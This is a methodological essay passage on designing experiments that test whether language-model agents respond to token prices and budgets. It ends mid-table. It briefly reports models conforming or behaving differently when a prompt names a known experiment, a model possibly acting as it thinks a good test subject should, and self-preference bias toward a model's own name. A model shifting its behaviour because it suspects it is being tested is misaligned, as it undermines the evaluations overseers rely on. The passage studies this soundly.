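Charging by the token also creates a problem for price experiments. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so the cost of each call depends on everything that came before it (*TokenCast*, 2026). Suppose a search returns 3,000 tokens of text. At a weight of 0.17, that text adds 510 to the cost of every call after the first reading. Ten more calls would add 5,100, but if the agent searched just before its last call, there would be no further cost. The agent therefore faces a price that depends on timing and that nobody has told it. An experimenter can avoid this by charging only for new text, or by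 giving each kind of action a fixed price regardless of what it costs to run.

### A higher limit can lower the bill

The number of tokens a model uses can differ from the limit an operator sets. In *Think Again or Think Longer*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ran a small Qwen model with limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on its first attempt at each problem. If the attempt ended without an answer, a second call extracted one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, doubling the limit increased average use by only 19%, from 4,313 tokens to 5,124, including prompts and second calls. On easier school problems, average use fell from 1,180 to 1,157, because the higher limit let more first attempts finish and fewer second calls were needed.

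The analysis should use the realised cost, which the ledger records after each action. If the experimenters had used the configured limit instead, they would have concluded that the second condition was twice as expensive. The limit still matters, because it determines which attempts get to finish. On the competition problems, accuracy rose from 59% to 76% with the higher limit, and many of the attempts that failed under the lower limit had been cut off by it.

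Reasoning makes this worse when it shares a token limit with the answer. In a pilot with 200 problems from each of two sets, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off. Under tight limits, the model did worse on both sets when reasoning was on. On the harder set, it solved 47.5% of the problems without reasoning. With reasoning, it solved 19.5% and used more than twice as many tokens. A tight limit can therefore make a model look less able when it has only run out of room to answer.

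### Unfinished answers that look frugal

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) borrows a method from medical statistics, where a study may end before researchers learn what happened to every patient. It sorts answers into right, wrong and unfinished, and treats the full length of an unfinished answer as unknown. In one example, the model must find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one attempt and a wrong answer after 3,032 in another. In a third, it was still calculating when it reached the 4,096-token cap.

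Suppose the cap had been 2,000, and the model had written the same text up to the cap. The recorded lengths would be 1,478, 2,000 and 2,000.

| Measure | Cap of 4,096 | Cap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded length | 2,869 tokens | 1,826 tokens |
| Right, wrong, unfinished | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Accuracy among finished answers | 50% | 100% |

The model does nothing differently under the lower cap, even though average length falls by 36% and accuracy appears to double. Accuracy among finished answers rises only because the cap removes a wrong answer from the count. The share of all attempts that end in a right answer is still one in three.

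Jiang and colleagues' approach also suggests a way to tell truncation from economising. If a lower cap only cuts answers off, the share that finish within, say, 1,000 tokens should stay the same, because the cap has not yet been reached. If the model is economising, more answers should finish by that point. Experimenters should therefore compare the share of answers finished at each length rather than average lengths. They should do the same for agents, counting a refused call or an exhausted balance as unfinished work.

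The distinction is especially important when comparing models, because a cap that barely affects one model can account for most of another's failures. Across 2,787 mathematics questions and ten model versions, Jiang and colleagues found that the weaker Qwen models mostly failed by giving short, wrong answers. Several stronger models wrote longer responses, and their failures more often came from reaching the cap. But Gemma4-31B, one of the strongest, gave short answers and rarely reached the cap.

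### Budgets too large to matter

A budget that is too large causes the opposite problem. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave models 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling a company's accounts, and graded the results against lists of criteria. In one experiment, five models had budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. The researchers converted each budget into tokens at the model's prices, and the software showed the model an estimate of its remaining tokens at every step.

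The $50 cap constrained between 0% and 16.9% of runs, depending on the model. Benchek and colleagues report that models used 64.7% of this budget on average. That figure may describe only the highest-spending model they name, Claude Fable 5, whose average of $32.36 per run is also 64.7% of $50. Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25, about a tenth of the budget. Either way, most runs ended because the model treated the work as finished, not because it ran out of money.

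The same budget can be too small for one model and ample for another. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 and 55.2% with $50. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% with $1 and gained only 4.7 points over the same range. If an experimenter cut Muse Spark's budget from $50 to $40 and its spending stayed the same, the result wouldn't show whether the model responds to scarcity, because it would still have far more than it needed.

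The best check is to run the model without a budget first and record how many tokens it uses. The experimenter can then choose a budget below that number but above the floor that Nolasque and colleagues found at their two smallest budgets, where the model could not do anything useful. Later results also need checking, because if a model regularly finishes with many tokens left, the budget did not constrain it in those runs, even if the pilot suggested it would.

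A budget too large to constrain the model is still useful as a control. Benchek and colleagues found that three models scored slightly higher with a limit of five million tokens than with no limit. They suggest that a visible limit pushes a model to settle on an answer. Scarcity could not have caused any improvement in runs that stayed far below the limit, but the message about the limit might have. Comparing that message with a placebo sentence could test whether its content mattered.

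The accounting results also show why an experimenter should vary the budget on the same tasks. Larger budgets raised scores, but within a single budget the models tended to score lower on tasks where they used more tokens, because harder tasks take more tokens and models still fail them more often. Comparing runs that used many tokens with runs that used few would therefore wrongly suggest that using more tokens lowers scores.

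### Can models forecast what they will need?

To pace itself over several tasks, an agent needs a rough estimate of how much of its budget the remaining work will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make this estimate. An agent first attempted a task with no budget constraint. The researchers then replayed the record to the same model, pausing after every turn except the last. At each pause, they told the model how much it had used so far and asked it for a range for how much more it would need, or the answer "impossible" if it could no longer finish within the budget. They asked these questions during the replay rather than the original attempt because answering them also uses tokens.

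The tasks came from four settings. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the cap was 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, answering a question took several searches, and the cap was 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, agents had to fix real software problems within 160 turns. In a simulated warehouse, agents managed stock over 24 weeks with budgets for money, time and storage space. Lin and colleagues recorded 128 attempts per model in each setting except SWE-bench, where they recorded 64.

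They scored the ranges only on attempts that succeeded. The table gives the percentage of estimates whose range contained the true remaining cost.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3 | 23.1 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 36.5 | 45.1 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 20.7 | 8.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 24.7 |
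| Qwen3 235B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 17.3 |

Only one hit rate is above 50%, and no model is clearly best in more than one setting, though Opus and Sonnet nearly tie in Sokoban. A model could raise its hit rate by giving very wide ranges, so Lin and colleagues also used a score that rewards narrow ones. If a task actually takes 1,000 more tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6, while a range of 500 to 1,500 scores zero. Any range that doesn't include the actual number also scores zero.

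In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models guessed too low more often than too high. Success at the task correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates, at about 0.35. The models did more than extend their past spending in a straight line. In the warehouse setting, they mostly beat that method at predicting storage use, but they were often no better at predicting money.

The models were also slow to recognise when an attempt would fail. In attempts that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the final fifth of the attempt. Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that if software stopped an attempt at the first "impossible", it would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, depending on the model, and lower success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage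 points.

Training improved the yes-or-no judgement much more than the ranges. A small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban puzzle was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples. Its ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further training with rewards. The skill was also fairly specific to the task. Models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 kept only 17% to 36% of their trained score when tested on the other.

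These results measure forecasting, not cost-sensitivity, since the agents never had to act on their estimates. In a budget experiment, though, an agent that underestimates the remaining work will spend too much early on even if it responds to its balance, so running out of tokens is not good evidence that it ignores costs. The experimenter can reduce this problem by making prices predictable. A program could forecast the cost of the next step, as *TokenCast* does from records of earlier runs, but fixed prices are simpler and need no forecast.

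### A compensated price change in tokens

Suppose an agent has ten research questions to answer from one balance of 12,000 tokens. It can spend 600 tokens on a search, which returns a passage of fixed length, or 200 on a reasoning step, which lets it write a short note. Answers are free but have a strict length limit. Rereading the conversation is also free, so a search costs the same whenever the agent buys one.

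If the model can reason in private without drawing on its token budget, it has little need to use that budget for reasoning steps, much like an animal in an open economy. The experimenter should therefore turn off private reasoning and keep search requests too short to hold an argument.

A pilot without a budget shows whether the planned budget will limit the model. If the model typically runs 18 searches and 50 reasoning steps, it spends 18 × 600 + 50 × 200 = 20,800 tokens, so a budget of 12,000 forces it to cut searches, reasoning steps or both.

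The prompt describes the two actions without mentioning prices. Before the questions begin, the agent has to make two practice purchases of each kind and sees the deductions, much as the capuchins practised with each trader. The software then sets the opening balance. The prompt's wording stays the same, so the agent can learn of a price change only from the ledger's deductions.

Suppose the agent buys an average of 10 searches and 30 reasoning steps over many runs, which uses the whole balance. The experimenter then halves the price of a search to 300. The old purchases would now cost 10 × 300 + 30 × 200 = 9,000, so the compensated balance is 9,000. If the agent then buys 20 searches and 15 reasoning steps, it has shifted towards the action whose price fell, and searches' share of its spending has risen from 50% to 67%. This bundle would have cost 15,000 at the old prices, more than the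 original balance of 12,000, so the choice satisfies the weak axiom. Buying fewer than 10 searches and spending the rest on reasoning would violate it.

Compensation is particularly useful with models because they may follow a routine, such as buying one search and three reasoning steps for every question, whatever the prices.

| Price of a search | Opening balance | What the routine produces |
|---|---|---|
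| 600 | 12,000 | Ten questions finished, nothing left |
| 300 | 9,000 | Ten questions finished, nothing left |
| 600 | 9,000 | Balance runs out during the eighth question |
| 300 | 12,000 | Ten questions finished, 3,000 left |

With the compensated change, the routine leads to exactly the same purchases as before, so any steady shift towards searches must have another cause. Without compensation, the routine could be mistaken for a response. In the third row, the agent buys fewer searches than in the first only because it runs out of tokens. The experimenter should therefore compare the second and third rows, which have the same opening balance but different charges, by the mix of purchases over the first seven questions, before the balance runs out.

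The agent can face the same ten questions in every condition because, unlike a monkey, it remembers nothing from earlier runs. But its choices vary from run to run, so each condition needs many repetitions. In each one, the experimenter records refused purchases, leftover tokens and whether each answer was right, wrong or unfinished. The calculation above assumes that the agent spends its whole balance on searches and reasoning, so it no longer applies if the agent leaves a lot unspent.

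A final condition reverses the change by doubling the price of a search to 1,200 and raising the opening balance to 18,000, again just enough to cover the old purchases. An agent that responds to the price should buy fewer searches despite its larger balance, whereas one that spends freely when it sees a big number should not cut back.

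## How can an experiment separate the effect of a cost from the effect of mentioning it?

An operator who doubles the price of a search will usually update the price in the prompt as well. If the agent then searches less, either change could be responsible. An experimenter can separate the two effects with a crossed design, which pairs every stated price with every charged price.

Suppose an agent has ten questions to answer and a balance of 9,000 tokens, which it can spend on searches or on reasoning steps at 200 tokens each. The prompt gives the cost of a search as either 300 or 600 tokens. Independently of the prompt, the software deducts either 300 or 600 tokens per search, and it always shows the true balance. The experimenter runs all four versions many times and averages the number of searches in each.

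| | Charged 300 | Charged 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated 300 | 10 | 9 |
| Stated 600 | 6 | 5 |

Raising the stated price reduces searches by four at either charge (the wording effect), and raising the charge reduces them by one at either stated price (the charge effect). An experimenter who ran only the two versions with accurate prompts would see searches fall from 10 to 5 and might report that doubling the price halves them, even though four-fifths of the drop comes from the wording.

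A large wording effect doesn't prove that the agent is obeying a hint, because an agent that believes a search uses 600 tokens has a good reason to search less. At first, it will behave just like an agent that treats the higher figure as an instruction. The charge effect also combines the response to a higher charge per search with the response to a budget that covers fewer searches, because the budget here isn't raised to compensate.

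### Estimating both effects at once

With real data, the experimenter would fit a regression:

searches = *a* + *bS* + *cC* + *dSC* + error

*S* is 1 when the prompt states the higher price and 0 otherwise, and *C* is 1 when the ledger charges the higher price and 0 otherwise. In the example, *a* is 10, *b* is −4 and *c* is −1. The coefficient *d* is the interaction, the further change when both prices are high. Without an interaction, that version would have 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 searches, which matches the table, so *d* is zero.

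If the agent had made only two searches in that version, *d* would be −3. The charge would then remove one search under the lower stated price and four under the higher one. This might happen if the agent watched its balance only after the prompt drew attention to the price. The charge would then have no single effect, and *c* would describe only its effect under the lower stated price.

Interactions take much more data to detect than main effects of the same size. Suppose the number of searches per run has a standard deviation of 4, and each version has 100 independent runs. The standard error of the charge effect, averaged over both stated prices, is 4/√100 = 0.4, so an effect of −1 would be fairly clear. The standard error of the interaction is 0.8, and halving it would take 400 runs per version.

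The regression should use what the agent buys, because a model can write more about cost without changing what it does. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models from four families bid in sealed auctions. An instruction to reason about the worst case increased the share of responses containing worst-case reasoning from 2% to 43%, but the average bidding error fell only slightly, from $3.24 to $3.07. That average combined opposite effects: Claude and Gemma bid better with the instruction, while Gemini and GPT-4o bid worse. Experimenters should therefore estimate the effects for each model before pooling them.

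### Why a charge needs several rounds

The agent learns of a charge only from deductions, so the charge cannot affect its first search, although a stated price can. A test with one search and no practice purchases would therefore find no charge effect in any model.

For the same reason, totals for a whole run understate how strongly the agent responds to the charge once it has learned it. Suppose the higher stated price removes 0.4 searches from each of the ten questions, or four in total. The higher charge removes none from the first five questions and 0.2 from each of the last five, or one in total. The effect of the wording is four times that of the charge in the totals, but only twice as large in the last five questions. Practice purchases shorten the delay before the agent learns the charge.

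Estimating the effects separately for each question also helps show whether an agent believed the stated price or treated it as an instruction. An agent that believed the price should adjust its searching once it can tell from its balance that the stated price is wrong, so its wording effect should shrink and its charge effect should grow. An agent that took the higher price as a request to search sparingly has no reason to change. The last question is weak evidence for either pattern, because leftover tokens have no further use and even a careful agent may spend them freely.

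The measurement also has to end before the budget runs out. For example, an agent following the fixed routine of one search and three reasoning steps per question makes ten searches at the lower charge but only eight at the higher one, because its balance runs out during the eighth question. The experimenter would record a charge effect of −2 even though the agent followed the same routine at both charges.

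The average of nine searches in the table could arise if half of the runs follow this routine and stop at eight, while the other half use less reasoning and make all ten searches at either charge. Over the first seven questions, both groups would make seven searches whatever the charge. An agent that cut back after the fifth question would average 6.6 searches over those questions.

The experimenter should choose this window in advance and include every run in it. If runs are excluded once they exhaust the balance, the high-charge versions will mostly contain runs in which the agent spent little, and the agent would look more careful than it is.

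### Other effects of the words

The sentences that state prices of 300 and 600 differ by one digit, so comparing them controls for the amount of text. To test what happens when an operator adds a price to a prompt that had none, the experimenter also needs a placebo sentence of similar length in the same position. Suppose an agent makes 12 searches with no added sentence, 10.5 with a remark about the layout of the page, and 10 with a stated price of 300. The irrelevant remark alone reduces the count by 1.5, so most of the two-search drop after stating the price may have nothing to do with the price. Effects like this are realistic, since Nabi and colleagues found that an unrelated sentence alone raised the share of programming problems solved by 7.2 percentage points. Several placebos are safer than one, because any particular sentence may have its own effect.

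If the experimenter leaves the price out of the prompt, as in the compensated test, a difference in behavior between charges cannot come from the agent believing or obeying a stated figure. The experimenter can isolate the effect of the wording by stating a price of 600 and never charging it. Searches are then free, so if the agent searches less than it does when the same prompt states a price of 300, the reduction comes from the wording. If the agent starts searching more after several free purchases, it has probably noticed that its balance isn't falling.

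Words such as "cost" and "dollar" may affect a model because of what it has read about saving money. An invented name for the currency removes those associations, as in "Each search uses three plim". Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used an invented name for a similar reason in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of two language models. In one version they told GPT-4o that it was Kingo, a model that does not exist, and GPT-4o then matched nearly every word in Kingo's favour. Since one sentence in a prompt can give an invented name new associations, the experimenter should introduce the plim without calling it scarce or valuable.

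Invented names also give the model less information. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether a suggested number would influence the estimates of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The number had no effect on questions about familiar facts, but it almost entirely determined the estimates for invented commodities. Bose points out that relying on the only available clue may be rational. An agent that has never heard of a plim could similarly give a price in plims more weight than a price in tokens, so the experiment should use both currencies.

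Paraphrases guard against results that depend on one phrasing. Lehr and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4o with prompts that told it what it was not. When the prompt denied that it was ChatGPT and described it as a different prominent model, GPT-4o matched 42% of the words in GPT's favour. When the prompt instead denied that it was Gemini, the figure was 77%. With a shorter denial that excluded every model from the same company, the figures were 50% and 38%. Using only the longer phrasing would have led to the opposite conclusion from using only the shorter one.

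Testing several paraphrases of the sentence that states the cost averages out the effect of wording, which more runs of a single paraphrase can't do. If that effect has a standard deviation of 2 searches across paraphrases, a single paraphrase leaves an uncertainty of about 2 searches even after a million runs. Sixteen paraphrases, with enough runs of each, reduce it to 2/√16 = 0.5. Some paraphrases should state the same cost in a different tone, for example "only 600 tokens" and "as much as 600 tokens". If the tone changes the number of searches more than the stated cost does, the agent is probably treating the sentence as a hint about how to behave.

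### Subjects who try to help

Psychologists dealt with helpful subjects long before language models existed. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) described asking acquaintances for a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They tended to ask "Why?", while another group, who had agreed to take part in an experiment and were given the same instruction, typically asked "Where?"

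Orne's team also looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. They gave subjects about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and told them to keep working until the experimenter returned. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, subjects had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, but they still tended to continue for several hours. When asked later, subjects said the task must have been a test of endurance or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they show how readily people will find a purpose in an experiment and cooperate with it.

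Orne argued that subjects try to work out the hypothesis and help confirm it, which produces a demand effect. Clues to the hypothesis can come from the procedure itself. If researchers give the same test twice with something in between, any student can guess that they expect a change. An agent whose search price doubles halfway through a run has a similar clue. Orne thought it futile to try to remove all the clues, and recommended studying their influence and manipulating them where necessary.

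Such an explanation doesn't require a wish for approval. Zizzo (2010), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, distinguished social demand effects from purely cognitive ones, in which subjects use clues to decide what behaviour is appropriate. The cognitive kind applies naturally to a model that relies on its prompt to determine how to behave. Zizzo argued that such clues are usually a problem only when they push behaviour in the direction the hypothesis predicts. A prominent price does this in a test of whether agents search less when searches are expensive.

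One remedy is to test for a response that general thrift would not produce. If the experimenter raises the price of searches and increases the budget to compensate, an agent that responds to prices should shift from searches to reasoning steps, while an agent that has only picked up a hint to be frugal should cut both. Zizzo also recommended hiding the purpose of an experiment without lying about it. With an agent, the experimenter could vary the prices of several tools between runs so that the price of searching doesn't stand out.

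### Pushing subjects in both directions

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed a way to measure how much demand effects could matter. They deliberately pushed some participants to do more of something and others to do less. If this pressure is at least as strong as the clues already in the experiment, the behaviour that would occur without any demand effect lies between the two results.

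The same reasoning gives limits for the effect of a treatment. Let *a*⁺(1) and *a*⁻(1) be the treated group's averages after a push upwards and a push downwards, and let *a*⁺(0) and *a*⁻(0) be the same averages for the control group. The effect lies between *a*⁻(1) − *a*⁺(0) and *a*⁺(1) − *a*⁻(0).

About 19,000 people took part in seven online experiments with eleven standard tasks. In the weaker message, some participants read that the researchers expected people given these instructions to do more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected them to do less. The two groups' results differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. In the stronger message, participants read that they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or by doing less, and the results differed by about 0.6 standard deviations.

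In one task, participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for no extra pay or for a cent per 100 points. With the weaker push, the effect of the pay was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. The range was much wider with the stronger push, from 0.23 to 1.21, but still excluded zero.

The method fails if many subjects do the opposite of what the researcher seems to want. To check for this, de Quidt and colleagues had participants make the same choice before and after a strong push. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move, and 5% moved the other way, which is too few to affect the bounds much.

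For an agent, the experimenter could keep the stated price fixed and add a sentence such as "We expect agents with these instructions to search more than they normally would", or the same sentence with "less". The results might look like this:

| | Charged 300 | Charged 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed to search less | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Pushed to search more | 10.3 | 9.2 |

The largest possible reduction is 1.4 searches (from 10.3 to 8.9), and the smallest is 0.6 (from 9.8 to 9.2). Demand effects therefore could not explain the whole effect of the charge in this example, provided the push was strong enough to outweigh any hint in the falling balance.

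Because models follow instructions so readily, a strong push to search more or less may leave a range of possible charge effects too wide to be useful. Suppose agents pushed to search less average 7 searches at the lower charge and 6 at the higher one, while agents pushed to search more average 13 and 12. The effect of the higher charge could then be anywhere from 6 − 13 = −7 to 12 − 7 = +5. But the experimenter can still compare agents that received the same push, and in both pairs the higher charge removes one search. De Quidt and colleagues show that such a comparison can remove the bias if the push is so explicit that subjects have nothing left to infer from the treatment, and if they respond to it equally in both groups. In this example, the two pushes produce averages six searches apart at either charge.

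An agent might conclude from the added sentence, "We expect agents to search more," that searches are especially useful for these questions, which would change the preference the experimenter wants to measure. Paraphrasing the sentence can reveal some of this effect but may not remove it.

Researchers may also have reason to leave some demand effects in their estimates. De Quidt and colleagues note that when an experimenter acts as an employer, a worker's normal response to pay may include responding to what the employer seems to want. Likewise, an agent may read a high charge as a sign that its operator wants it to economise. It would probably do the same in deployment, so a prediction of its spending should include that response.

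*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence on people and concludes that it points to a limited impact, and that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. But developers train models to do what prompts ask, so the human figures offer little guidance about how much a hint will change a model's behavior.

### Telling a model to ignore the cost

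The experimenter can also instruct the agent to ignore what searches cost. If the agent still searches less at the higher charge, it can hardly be complying with a request for thrift, because it was told to do the opposite. If it searches equally often at both charges, the result is ambiguous, because an agent that normally responds to costs might have followed the instruction.

Lehr and colleagues used a comparable control to test whether models that favoured their own names were only playing a role. GPT-4o had no clear preference between GPT and Gemini when the prompt did not identify it, but it matched 94% of the words in GPT's favour when told that it was ChatGPT. The researchers added an instruction to be neutral, or to be neutral and unbiased. They expected a role-playing model to adopt the new role and lose most of its bias. The table gives the percentage of words matched in favour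 of the model's real name.

| Model and identity in the prompt | No added instruction | "Neutral" | "Neutral and unbiased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as ChatGPT | 94.3 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o as Gemini | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as Gemini | 98.9 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as ChatGPT | 55.6 | 52.5 | 48.1 |

The instruction weakened GPT-4o's preference slightly and left Gemini's almost unchanged. GPT-4o also refused the task in 91 of 480 attempts with the first instruction and 65 of 480 with the second. It never refused without them. The percentages exclude these refusals, so they understate how much the instruction changed GPT-4o's behaviour.

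The researchers repeated the control with more realistic tasks, such as rating job candidates who had praised one model or another. The models' ratings favoured the option associated with their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased reduced this only to 64.9%.

These results make it unlikely that the preference was a shallow performance that any request for neutrality would end, but they don't show where it came from. Role-play remains possible because the sentence that assigned the identity was still in the prompt, so the model could have continued to play a ChatGPT that considers itself neutral. The model may also not have classified its choice of words as biased, in which case the instruction would not have changed it.

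Assigning a model a role can also fail to produce the expected behaviour. Belotti and colleagues crossed their offers of pay with an instruction to behave like a human participant. Neither made a detectable difference to performance, even though a human participant would presumably care about the money. Nobody paid or charged the models anything, so the experiment tested the effects of two kinds of wording.

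A neutrality instruction in a budget experiment would have the same limits. If an agent told to be neutral about cost searched less at a higher stated price, it might still be treating the price as a hint. Varying the charge while keeping the prompt fixed avoids having to guess how the agent interprets "neutral".

### Do mismatched prices deceive the model?

In two of the four versions of the crossed design, the prompt gives the wrong price. Apart from any ethical objection, this may bias the results, because an agent that notices the error may stop trusting the rest of its prompt and make later choices partly out of suspicion. Human subjects can become suspicious even of honest researchers. Orne quotes one as saying, "Psychologists always lie!" An agent with no memory of earlier runs cannot learn suspicion from them, but its training data may include descriptions of deceptive experiments.

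The weaker push used by De Quidt and colleagues was not false, because it referred to participants who had read "these instructions", and the researchers did expect people who read the upward push to do more. An experimenter can likewise avoid false statements about prices by describing the stated price as an estimate and explaining that the balance shows the actual charge.

That description would still be misleading if all four versions were equally common, because the estimate would be wrong half the time and would contain no information about the charge. The experimenter can make the estimate correct in 80% of the runs. With 400 runs, each version with a correct estimate would have 160 and each version with a wrong one would have 40. At the same standard deviation of 4 searches, the standard error of the charge effect rises from 0.4 to 0.5 searches. This is a modest loss of precision,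 and it allows the prompt to describe the estimate's reliability accurately. If even that seems too misleading, the experimenter can leave out the stated price and vary only the charge, but the experiment then can't measure the effect of the wording.

### What if the model recognises the experiment?

Models are trained on descriptions of many famous experiments, including how the subjects behaved. Bose tested how much naming one in a prompt matters. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. Bose showed three open models a transcript with scripted wrong answers and then asked for their own answers.

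When the prompt presented the line comparison as a routine group task, the models almost never conformed. When it named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials, while two Llama models still gave the right answer nearly every time. In its conforming responses, gpt-oss-120B wrote down the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the group, so it had not misjudged the lines.

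Naming the experiment had a smaller effect on gpt-oss-120B when Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols; the model then conformed in 39.2% of trials. Llama 3.3 70B conformed only when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. With that prompt, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols, which suggests that it was recalling Asch's experiment in particular.

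The prompt in Bose's study named the experiment, and the name may have acted as an instruction to conform, so Bose does not claim that the models recognised the experiment by themselves. The study also did not test the effect of a false label. A budget experiment could control for labelling by presenting the same task as ordinary research work, as a study of responses to prices, and as a study of something unrelated, such as conformity. If the charge affects spending only when the prompt mentions prices, the result is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in normal use. Unfamiliar questions and tools would make it harder for the model to recall a textbook result.

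A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the wording effect more than the charge effect. The prompt is the same at both charges, so it gives the model the same initial reason for suspicion. To produce a charge effect, the model would still have to notice how fast its balance was falling and search less as a result. This would count as cost-sensitivity even if the model were acting as it thought a good subject should. Records of real use could help show whether it would do the same in deployment.

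### Could training have left a habit of brevity?

A model may also use few tokens because its training rewarded short answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A length penalty lowers the scores of longer attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, minus 0.1 points for every 1,000 tokens. A correct answer then scores 0.9 at 1,000 tokens and 0.6 at 4,000, so training favours the shorter one. The model might then remain brief even when tokens are plentiful.

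A penalty on every token encourages brevity whatever the budget is. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* penalized only going over budget, so a model with a large budget was free to write at length. If training includes budgets of different sizes, such a penalty can teach a model to adjust to its budget.

Testing at a single cost cannot distinguish a response to cost from a general habit of brevity. Suppose one agent makes four searches whether each costs 300, 600 or 1,200 tokens, while another makes six, four and three. Both make four searches at 600 tokens, but only the second responds to the cost. The experimenter should lower the cost as well as raise it, because an agent that already searches as little as it can cannot search less when the cost rises.

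Training could also produce a more specific habit, such as finishing whenever the displayed balance falls below 2,000. An agent with this habit would seem to respond to a higher charge, because its balance would fall below 2,000 sooner. It would meet the definition of cost-sensitivity, but only within a narrow range of numbers.

To detect whether an agent has merely learned to stop at a particular balance, the experimenter can multiply every figure in the ledger by ten. The opening balance becomes 90,000, a search costs 3,000 and a reasoning step costs 2,000. The agent can afford exactly what it could before, so if it weighs prices against its budget, it should buy the same things. If it has learned to stop when its balance reaches 2,000, it will now continue until it has almost nothing left.

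## Do prices in a prompt change choices when nothing is at stake?

A language model can buy less as a price rises even when it pays nothing. Several research teams have shown prices to models and recorded their choices without deducting anything from a balance, and some of the results look like textbook demand curves. In the terms of the crossed design, these teams varied the stated price while the charged price stayed at zero, so any response they found was a response to text.

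### Votes on a tax that nobody will collect

Economists sometimes need to value something that isn't sold, such as a cleaner river. One method is to describe a policy and its cost to people and ask how they would vote. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models the text of a published survey of American households. Each model advised a family of four on whether to vote for cleaner water, paid for by a yearly tax over five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000, and each model answered every version ten times.

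For a family with an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes less often as the tax rose. At $3,000, Sonnet 5 never voted yes and Terra did so 8% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at the highest tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the policy cleaned up a river basin away from the family's home, but voted yes at almost any tax level when the basin was local.

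A falling curve is a weak test, so Alexander and Kling also tested scope, the principle that a policy that delivers more should be worth at least as much as one that delivers less. They defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. One test compared the local basin with a region about 25 times larger that included it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the local basin in five of eight comparisons. In one of these, a fitted curve put Sonnet 4.5's value at $919 a year for the region and $1,620 for the local basin alone.

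Willingness to pay should also rise with income, and it never fell in 69 comparisons. But the increase was too large in the two newest models. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, their estimates rose by 1.0% to 2.2% for each 1% of extra income, while studies of people usually find well under 1%.

These tests check whether a model's answers are consistent, but a model could pass them by following a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant water, without weighing anything else. The models have probably also read research on what such surveys should find. A model that votes yes at every tax level has no switching point, so most of its comparisons aren't scored. Haiku's near-perfect record on scope therefore means very little.

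Haiku's flat curve doesn't prove that it ignores money, either. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax a household earning $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, yet it voted for a $3,000 tax on a poorer family every time. A tendency to answer yes could explain the contradiction. The prompt listed "No" first, so Haiku wasn't just taking the first option, but the researchers had not yet tried the opposite order.

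### A shopper on a tight budget

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) found that a few words in the prompt determined whether prices affected models' choices at all in a supermarket experiment. The researchers showed models pictures of shelves with 12 products, such as soft drinks, each with a letter and a price tag. They set each price at random to 0.8, 1 or 1.25 times the product's list price. The model had to name the letter of the product it would put in its basket. One prompt addressed "a shopper" and the other "a shopper on a tight budget". The models saw the same shelves with both prompts, but only the budget prompt mentioned the price tags.

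| Model | Found the product with a given price | Elasticity, shopper | Elasticity, shopper on a tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|
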